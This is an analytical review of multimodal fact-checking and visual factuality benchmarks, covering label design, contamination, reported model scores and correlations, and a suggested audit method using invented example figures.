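Out-of-context pairs can also be easy to tell from true ones without checking any facts. *NewsCLIPpings* pairs a caption about an army helicopter rescuing flood survivors in Pakistan with a picture of people wading towards a boat, with no helicopter visible. *Similarity over Factuality* (2024) measured the similarity between caption and picture embeddings and found a median of 0.27 for true pairs and 0.19 for mismatched ones. Comparing embeddings therefore gives a program a useful clue without any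 information about the story.

### When a picture proves nothing

The veracity task has a different problem, which is that it has only two labels and treats every image that doesn't support a claim as refuting it. For example, the claim that elephants find humans cute appears a second time in the paper, next to a picture of plants. Wang and colleagues write that this picture makes the claim impossible to verify, but the benchmark has no label for that.

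Suppose a model sees a picture of a fern with the claim that the Louvre was once a royal palace. The claim is true, but the picture is irrelevant, so the correct answer under MFC-Bench's rule is "no". A model that answers from its knowledge of history therefore gets this wrong, even though a model that only checks whether the picture and the claim are on the same subject gets it right.

Mocheg has a third label, "not enough information", for cases like this. Each of its labels is also based on all the evidence collected for a claim, which includes nearly three times as many paragraphs as images. A single picture often isn't enough to decide a question that a fact-checker settled by reading. Even the supporting picture shows only that one elephant was friendly, and no photograph could establish how elephants see people.

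The fact-checkers were nevertheless right on 96% of the veracity items. The paper attributes this both to their skill and to high correlation within the dataset, which let them draw on experience. Models can probably pick up such patterns too.

### The case for the design

Wang and colleagues defend the two labels as a simple way to compare models across very different kinds of misinformation. They point out that the three tasks range from fairly easy to hard, and they answer the charge that the test is too simple by noting that even the best models did poorly on manipulation. That is a fair reply to someone who expects every model to get full marks, but it doesn't show that the items test factual knowledge, because low scores can also come from a tendency to answer "no" or from labels that don't fit the question.

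The paper compares its test to the steps of real fact-checking. The benchmark supplies the claims, so a model doesn't have to find them. The model then "retrieves" evidence from its own parameters and gives a verdict. The comparison is weakest at the retrieval step, because fact-checkers mostly deal with recent events, which a trained model may know nothing about.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. The items may not capture how much a verdict depends on context, and they do not track how facts change over time. They also call for more languages, audio, and a closer look at why models reach their verdicts.

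An evaluator using MFC-Bench to test factual accuracy could report results for swapped faces and for replaced places or times separately, and drop the veracity items with irrelevant pictures. Results for each kind of alteration should appear next to the score for always giving the same answer, since that baseline differs between kinds.

### Real claims and a search engine

Later benchmarks use claims that people actually spread, and most let models look for evidence. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) collected 25,000 claims for *VeriTaS* from 104 fact-checking organisations. The claims are in 54 languages, and some include pictures or videos while others are text only. The researchers add 1,000 claims every quarter so that some are always newer than the models.

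VeriTaS covers much the same questions as MFC-Bench, but applies them in order to a single claim: whether the picture is authentic, whether the claim puts it in the right context, whether the claim is true, and whether it leaves out something important. The answers produce one score from −1 (unacceptable as presented) to +1 (acceptable), with 0 for full uncertainty. An altered picture does not count against a claim that describes it correctly, so VeriTaS avoids confusing fake images with false statements.

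The researchers measure the average squared difference between a model's score and the reference. If the reference is +1, the squared difference is 1 for an answer of 0 and 4 for an answer of −1. This table shows some results for claims from the first quarter of 2026. Accuracy is the share of claims that a model correctly classified as negative, uncertain or positive.

| Model | Error without search | Error with search | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
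|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 45.3% | 59.6% |

Without search, Claude Opus 4.6 has the smallest error but is almost 20 points less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash. Claude evidently gave more cautious scores, which often fell in the uncertain group but rarely incurred the four-point penalty. Which model is better depends on how much harm a confident mistake would do.

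With search, Claude's error is 0.183, the same as if it reversed about one verdict in 22 and got the others exactly right. Rothermel and colleagues would accept an error of 0.1.

The tendency to prefer one verdict persists. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.049 on unacceptable claims and 1.210 on acceptable ones. It had apparently learned a bias toward rejecting anything that looks like a claim for fact-checking. Outside the benchmark, that bias would usually lead to the correct verdict, since only about 0.3% of the published fact-checks that the researchers processed concerned a claim that was acceptable as it stood.

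Language models rewrote false claims into true ones to balance the benchmark, and the rewritten claims make up about half of it. Four language models read the original fact-checks and produced the reference scores. People also scored 204 claims, and their scores and the models' scores fell in the same group 97.5% of the time. People flagged about 5% of the claims as faulty, mostly because a picture or video was missing.

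### Claims that a model can check from memory

Checking a new claim does not always require new knowledge. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims from fact-checks published in the last three months of 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory, then compared its evidence with that in the professional article. Depending on the model and the measure of similarity, 17–29% of the claims had enough overlap to count as potentially contaminated.

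This is a wider meaning of contamination than usual, because the models had not necessarily seen the claim. Often they could check it by combining older facts, as when someone revives a rumour that fact-checkers had already checked. The similarity test is approximate. It agreed with human judgement on 76% of a sample with one of the researchers' two embedding models and 82% with the other.

He and colleagues found that such claims can raise a model's macro F1 by up to 11.3 points. On the claims that none of the six models could support from memory, no model reached a macro F1 of 56. Claims that models can support from memory inflate the score when a developer is testing how well a system finds evidence about breaking news, so they should be removed from that test. But they are the only fair questions in the set for testing parametric knowledge, because a model can't have learned about events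 that happened after its training ended.

### Whether the evidence supports the verdict

A model can reach the right verdict for bad reasons, particularly when most claims are false. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 1,297 real claims about images. The correct verdict is "refuted" for 78.1% of the 352 claims in the test set, so a system that refuted everything would have high accuracy. The organisers therefore give credit for a verdict only if the system has also found enough of the evidence that human annotators used.

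The winning team scored 54.6%, three claims ahead of the runner-up's 53.7%. The organisers' baseline scored 11.4%. Systems did worst on claims whose correct verdict was that the evidence is insufficient or conflicting, and the winner got none of the insufficient-evidence claims right. There were only about 20 claims in these two categories, but they matter here because MFC-Bench, which has only two labels, leaves such cases out.

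The condition depends on how accurately software grades the evidence. The software's ratings of how fully a system had covered the reference evidence had a correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings, compared with 0.50 between two people's ratings. For the winning team, whose evidence was all text, the software's correlation with people was close to zero. That team may therefore have received no credit for some correct verdicts and undeserved credit for others.

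*Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) removes the search step by giving every model the same excerpts from news articles. Its benchmark, X-POSE, has 5,704 posts from the social network X, about half of them misleading. The labels come from Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate. Macro F1 was 61.3 for Gemini 3 Flash, 57.5 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 57.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with about 50 for random guessing. A small network that the researchers trained for the task reached 63.1, but with only 557 test posts, its lead over Gemini is within sampling error.

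Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. One post was a joke that a politician behind a bulletproof barrier looked frozen in an ice cube. The benchmark counts it as misinformation, although only 7 of 192 raters found its note helpful. On the 120 posts where at least 90% of raters approved of the note, Claude's score rose to 65.4.

X-POSE also shows how misleading scores on an older benchmark can be. A simple program that only measures the similarity between the picture, the text and the retrieved evidence scores 90.0% on a version of NewsCLIPpings with evidence from the web, but 53.4 on X-POSE. Searches for the news pictures in NewsCLIPpings often return the original article, so a close match is a sign that the pair is genuine.

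### Edits that contradict a fact

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest to fixing the manipulation task with *WorldFact-Bench*. They took 1,274 pictures that each show a fact they could confirm from a source, and changed only that fact while trying to keep everything else natural. For instance, an altered film poster might credit an actor who was not in the film. The model receives one picture at a time, without a caption or a hint about what to check, and has to classify it as real or fake.

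Programs built to detect fake images could hardly distinguish the altered pictures from the originals, which suggests that the edits left few traces they could use. The best program flagged 17.6% of the altered pictures as fake, but also 13.0% of the originals. To do better, a model has to know, or look up, who was in the film.

The main score is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model accepts the original and rejects the altered version. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Of the six general models that judged the pictures without search, Gemini 3.5 Flash did best with 32.2%. It accepted 95% of the originals but rejected only 36% of the altered ones. Kimi K2.6 scored 12.9% on its own and 26.9% when it could retrieve information.

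Random guessing, however, would get both pictures in a pair right 25% of the time, which is better than five of those six models. These models score below that level because they mostly give both pictures in a pair the same answer, which can't be right for both, and not because they are worse than chance at telling the pictures apart. The separate figures for originals and altered pictures are more informative. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 86.3% of the originals and 81.5% of the altered pictures, so it could barely distinguish them, while Gemini accepted 95.0% of the originals and 64.2% of the altered pictures.

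## Do these benchmarks measure factual knowledge or general visual understanding?

Critics say that models can do well on most popular benchmarks, unlike WorldFact-Bench, without knowing specific facts. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A factuality score should depend on how many specific facts a model knows.
2. A model can answer most questions in the popular suites by seeing, reading, counting or using everyday sense.
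3. Scores on these suites therefore say little about how many specific facts a model knows.

The counts in earlier sections support the second premise, because questions that need an outside fact make up about 14% to 29% of MMBench, MMStar, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA.

A benchmark with few factual questions barely tests factual knowledge directly, but its scores could still predict factual accuracy if models that see well also tend to know a lot. Similarly, height predicts vocabulary among children because both increase with age. Reading the questions in MMBench can't show whether its scores predict factual accuracy. That requires comparing the same models' results on MMBench and on a test of factual knowledge.

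### Who makes the argument

The best-known critics each had a new benchmark to justify, and they argue partly through tables that compare it with older ones. The table in *SimpleVQA* lists 12 other benchmarks. In the "Factuality" column, SimpleVQA is the only image benchmark with a tick, and the other seven, including MMBench and MMMU, have crosses. The table doesn't include the criteria for a tick, and it has a cross for reasoning next to DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems, so the crosses alone are weak evidence.

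Gu and colleagues write that researchers often use OK-VQA and A-OKVQA to assess factuality although both cover too little knowledge, and they give as an example that A-OKVQA has only seven categories. However, their table wrongly describes OK-VQA as 8,062 exam questions and A-OKVQA as 125 questions in Chinese. These figures match two text-only benchmarks in SimpleVQA's table, AGI-Eval and ChineseFactEval, so someone probably reused the rows and changed only the names. The figure of seven categories appears in the same row as the 125 Chinese questions, so it may well be wrong too. Jain and colleagues' audit of OK-VQA supports the complaint better.

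Zhou and colleagues object that MMMU and MMStar mix knowledge with multi-step reasoning, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed. They also object that SimpleVQA, unlike their own WorldVQA, mixes visual recognition with recall of facts.

### SimpleVQA's own mix of questions

The second premise also holds for part of SimpleVQA, which sorts its questions into nine tasks. Four of these tasks make up 32% of the benchmark: text processing (about 10%), quantity and position (about 10%), object attributes (6.5%), and logic and science (5%). Models can presumably answer many of these questions by reading, counting or calculating. The other 68% covers places and buildings, object identification, people and emotions, times and events, and art and culture.

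GPT-4o's weakness on art and culture, for instance, isn't visible in its total score. The table below splits the scores of five models into the two groups. The group figures are averages of the task scores, weighted by the number of questions, so they only approximate true F-scores.

| Model | Overall F-score | Text, quantity, attributes, logic (32%) | Places, objects, people, events, art (68%) |
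|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.4 | 63.8 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9 | 59.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.8 | 61.4 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 59.8 | 43.9 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 46.8 | 63.0 | 39.1 |

All five models did much better on the smaller group. InternVL leads GPT-4o by about three points on that group but trails it by about five on the rest. Someone who wants a model for questions about buildings and paintings would underestimate the difference if they looked only at the overall scores, which are 2.3 points apart.

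The split is rough. A question about an object may only require identifying the kind of pastry in the picture, and a question under logic and science may depend on a scientific fact. The logic and science task, with about 102 questions, is also too small to hold all 200 mathematics problems that the developers selected from DynaMath. If all 200 reached the final version, about half must be in other tasks, most likely quantity and position.

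The objection also applies to FACTS Multimodal, in which Cheng and colleagues mix the two kinds of question.

### SHALE: perception and knowledge in the same models

A fairer test of the argument would measure perception and knowledge separately in the same models. *SHALE* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for 21 models, using more than 30,000 image-instruction pairs. It covers 12 aspects of perception, such as colour, count, posture and spatial relations, and six domains of knowledge: sports, politics, entertainment, religion, geography and culture.

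Software produced nearly all of the data. To test perception, it filled in a template to get a description such as "A toy bear in brown in front of a television", and an image generator drew the scene. Because the description already contained the answer, the software could also write the question ("What is the color of the teddy bear in the image?"). To test knowledge, the software took claims about an entity from the summary of its Wikipedia article and changed key details to make false versions.

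Yan and colleagues report a score for every aspect and domain. The table shows simple averages of these scores, in per cent, for five of the models on undistorted images, with each model's rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Model | Perception (12 aspects) | Knowledge (6 domains) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.9 (1st) | 84.0 (5th) |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 89.2 (2nd) | 90.2 (1st) |
| InternVL3-8B | 83.9 (8th) | 71.8 (15th) |
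| Phi-3-Vision | 78.7 (11th) | 57.0 (19th) |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 72.9 (14th) | 79.4 (8th) |

Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between average perception and knowledge scores is 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. Perception scores therefore predict fairly well which models score higher on knowledge. This counts against the strong version of the conclusion, that general scores are almost useless for predicting factual knowledge.

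Perception scores predict knowledge scores much less well among models of similar quality. Among the eight models best at perception, the rank correlation falls to 0.52. InternVL3-8B beats mPLUG-Owl2 by 11 points on perception but loses to it by almost eight on knowledge. People choosing a model usually compare a few good ones, so for them a general score is a poor substitute for a test of facts.

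SHALE also has problems as a test of knowledge. All the sports scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that this domain has only 32 questions, but excluding it leaves Phi-3-Vision in 19th place. The question templates have a slot for the entity, and if the software filled it with a name, the model wouldn't have to recognise anything in the picture. The researchers acknowledge that generated pictures may not capture the complexity of real scenes.

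They also conclude that most of the top models struggle more with facts than with perception. The average scores only weakly support this, because Qwen-VL-Max, the best model overall, scored slightly higher on knowledge than on perception. The gap between the two scores also depends on how obscure the chosen facts are.

### Correlations between benchmarks

A direct test of the argument against MMBench would compare how the same models rank on MMBench and on SimpleVQA or WorldVQA. Neither the SimpleVQA paper nor the WorldVQA paper includes this comparison. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) provide the nearest substitute in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*. They tested 15 models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on four older sets of labelled pictures, which cover flowers, pets, food and a wide range of other objects. Each question had five options,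 and a CLIP model chose the four wrong names that best matched the picture. They compared the results with the models' averages on eight general benchmarks.

The average score on the general benchmarks was about 48% for both CogVLM-Chat and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-13B, so it did not distinguish between them. But CogVLM-Chat chose the right name for 77.3% of the pictures, and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-13B did so for 58.1%.

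Ghosh and colleagues also trained their own models, changing one part at a time. The general score in this table is the average of the MMMU, MMBench and MMStar scores. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Naming | General |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, similar to LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| Better language model | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| Better image encoder | 68.0% | 49.5% |
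| Language model also trained on captions | 73.4% | 49.9% |

The last two changes together raised naming by 10.4 points and the general score by only 1.6. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that improving the models' naming barely raised their scores on the popular suites. However, it covers only recognition, and mostly the names of kinds of things, not of individual people or buildings.

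Results within MMBench suggest something similar. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared how more than 100 models ranked on each ability MMBench tests. Among the 50 best models, rankings on celebrity recognition consistently correlated weakly with rankings on the other abilities. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to celebrity recognition depending on knowledge, while the other abilities mostly measure perception. Models' refusals to name people may also contribute to the low correlations.

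But understanding of natural relationships, such as predation, correlated strongly with the other abilities, although the MMBench paper says it needs outside knowledge too. Perhaps any good model knows that wolves hunt sheep, while knowledge of faces varies more with the training data. Among the 50 worst models, nearly all the abilities were correlated, as one would expect if a weak model is weak at everything.

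Almost any two benchmarks can look related because better models tend to score higher on both. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the average correlation between tasks across 45 models was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 once the researchers controlled for each model's general ability. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between MMMU-Pro and a set of tests of basic visual ability. *DatBench* finds a correlation of 0.76 between its general and mathematics categories and concludes that suites such as MMBench and MMMU-Pro mainly test abstract reasoning. By the same reasoning, the 0.81 correlation would show that MMMU-Pro mainly tests basic visual ability. Differences in general ability could explain both correlations.

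The correlation between two benchmarks can change from positive to negative depending on which models are included. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that scores on two tests for text-only models, one of mathematics and one of reasoning, had a correlation of +0.50 across 4,576 models but −0.64 within a subset of 188. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size.

Sha and Zhao also propose a way to check whether a benchmark's categories measure different things. It breaks a table of results down into independent patterns of variation between models. If pattern *i* accounts for a share *λ*ᵢ of the variation, the effective dimensionality is

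ED = 1 / Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ²

If one pattern accounts for 80% and two others for 10% each, ED = 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 1.5, so the results look almost as if the benchmark measured one ability. MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, has an ED of only 1.1, even though its 14 subjects range from biology to economics. Separate headings for perception and knowledge therefore do not prove that a benchmark measures two abilities.

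The label "knowledge" can also be misleading. *Cambrian-1* (2024) grouped benchmarks by how models score on them and labelled one of the four groups "Knowledge". *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* (2025) lists ScienceQA, MMMU, MathVista and AI2D under a similar heading. These benchmarks test school and college subjects, so a high average on them is little help in judging whether a model will date a cathedral correctly.

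Tests meant to measure visual factuality don't always rank models in the same order either. Eight models were tested on both SimpleVQA and ChineseSimpleVQA, and the rank correlation between their SimpleVQA scores and their scores on ChineseSimpleVQA's knowledge questions is only about 0.55. GPT-4o mini came last of the eight on SimpleVQA but fourth on ChineseSimpleVQA, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B came second on SimpleVQA and sixth on ChineseSimpleVQA. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and language may explain some of the difference, since half of SimpleVQA is in English.

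### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the older benchmarks can reply that recognition is part of factual accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a blind person who asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat. A model that mistakes a destroying angel for a white button mushroom, and adds that button mushrooms are edible, has recalled a true fact but given a potentially fatal answer. So a question that asks only for a name can test factuality well. This argument applies to the celebrity questions in MMBench and to all of WorldVQA, but it hardly applies to questions about the mood of a picture or the number of apples in it, which a model can answer without knowing any names.

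Common sense is a kind of knowledge, so a model's answer that people wear cycling helmets to keep their hair dry is a factual error, even if the real reason isn't in an encyclopedia. Some statistical evidence supports treating OK-VQA and A-OKVQA as tests of knowledge. In *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained four models on 23 tasks, one at a time, and measured how each round of training changed the models' results on 29 tasks. Tasks that benefit from the same training probably need similar skills.

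One general factor dominated the results. When Tiong and colleagues removed it and looked only at question answering, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA formed their own group, separate from everyday visual questions, in both the direct-answer and multiple-choice versions. The models are old, and the analysis doesn't show whether the shared skill is common sense or recall of specific facts. But it suggests that the two benchmarks measure something that ordinary questions about images miss. The critics' first premise would then depend heavily on the word "specific", and a developer who cares about everyday mistakes has no reason to accept that premise.

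A third defence is that general suites were never presented as tests of factual knowledge. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe MMBench, SEED and MMMU as tests of complex reasoning across images and text, and MMBench's developers present it as a test of many abilities. On this view, which seems correct, the fault lies with people who cite an MMBench score as proof that a model gets its facts right. The defence doesn't apply to SimpleVQA, which is presented as a factuality benchmark, or to MFC-Bench, whose "non-factual" label covers edited pictures as well as false claims.

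The critics' remedy may also be too narrow, since a test of names alone can miss most of the difference between two models. In Gu and colleagues' results, o1-preview led GPT-4o by 1.6 points on names and 9.7 points on facts.

Even after these replies, the critics have good evidence for a narrower claim, that a single total from a mixed benchmark is a poor measure of how many specific facts a model can state about pictures. The critics' own benchmarks have the same problem when they mix abilities, and it persists with newer models. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests only perception, GPT-6 Astra ranks first outright in 11 of 21 abilities but trails Qwen-3.8-Max on colour.

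### Auditing a benchmark with 100 questions

Anyone with access to a benchmark's questions can check what its total measures. The audit starts with a random sample of 100 questions. Two people label each one independently, before they see any model's answers, according to the most demanding thing it requires:

- **Sight:** looking, reading or counting is enough.
- **Common sense:** the answer also takes everyday experience.
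- **Name:** the answer is the name of the specific thing in the picture.
- **Fact:** the answer is a specific fact about that thing, which the picture doesn't show.

A question can be labeled as testing sight or common sense if a careful adult who had never heard of its subject could still answer it. The two people labeling the questions should report how often they agreed, and separately list questions with ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key.

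The auditors then run each model up to three times. In the first run, the model gets the picture and the question. In the second, they remove the picture without telling the model and count refusals separately. In the third, which covers only the questions labelled "fact", they leave out the picture and replace "this building" with the building's name to test whether the model can recall the fact at all.

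*Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses this third run on a large scale. The researchers asked models from four families text-only questions about species and landmarks, and kept a fact only if all four answered correctly under two versions of the prompt. This left 21,355 of the 205,194 candidate facts, or 10.4%. If one of those models later fails a question about a photograph, the researchers have good reason to think it knew the fact.

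The following figures are invented to show how to read the results. Models A and B both answer 73 of 100 questions correctly in the normal run. The table gives the number of correct answers under each label.

| Label | Questions | A, normal | A, no picture | A, named | B, normal | B, no picture | B, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 45 | 41 | 12 | – | 35 | 10 | – |
| Common sense | 20 | 17 | 9 | – | 15 | 8 | – |
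| Name | 15 | 9 | 1 | – | 11 | 1 | – |
| Fact | 20 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 25 | – | 73 | 23 | – |

A and B have the same total score, but B answers twice as many of the factual questions. A fails 11 of the 20 even when given the name, so its developers should mainly work on its knowledge. B recalls 16 of the facts when given the name but only 12 when given the picture, so it has relatively more to gain from better recognition, or from a better link between recognition and recall. The three or four factual questions that each model answers without the picture should be checked, because their wording may reveal the subject.

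A sample of 100 questions is large enough to show roughly what a benchmark contains. If 20 of them need a fact, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%. But those 20 questions are too few to compare models. If one model answers 6 correctly and another answers 12, the gap is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 15. With 200 factual questions, the standard error would fall to about 5, so auditors who want to rank models should keep labelling until they have that many.

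Readers can also use the scores by label to weight a benchmark for their own use. Suppose a museum expects 50% of its visitors' questions to ask for a fact, 30% to ask for a name, and 10% each to fall under sight and common sense. With those weights, model A would score 51% and model B 67%.
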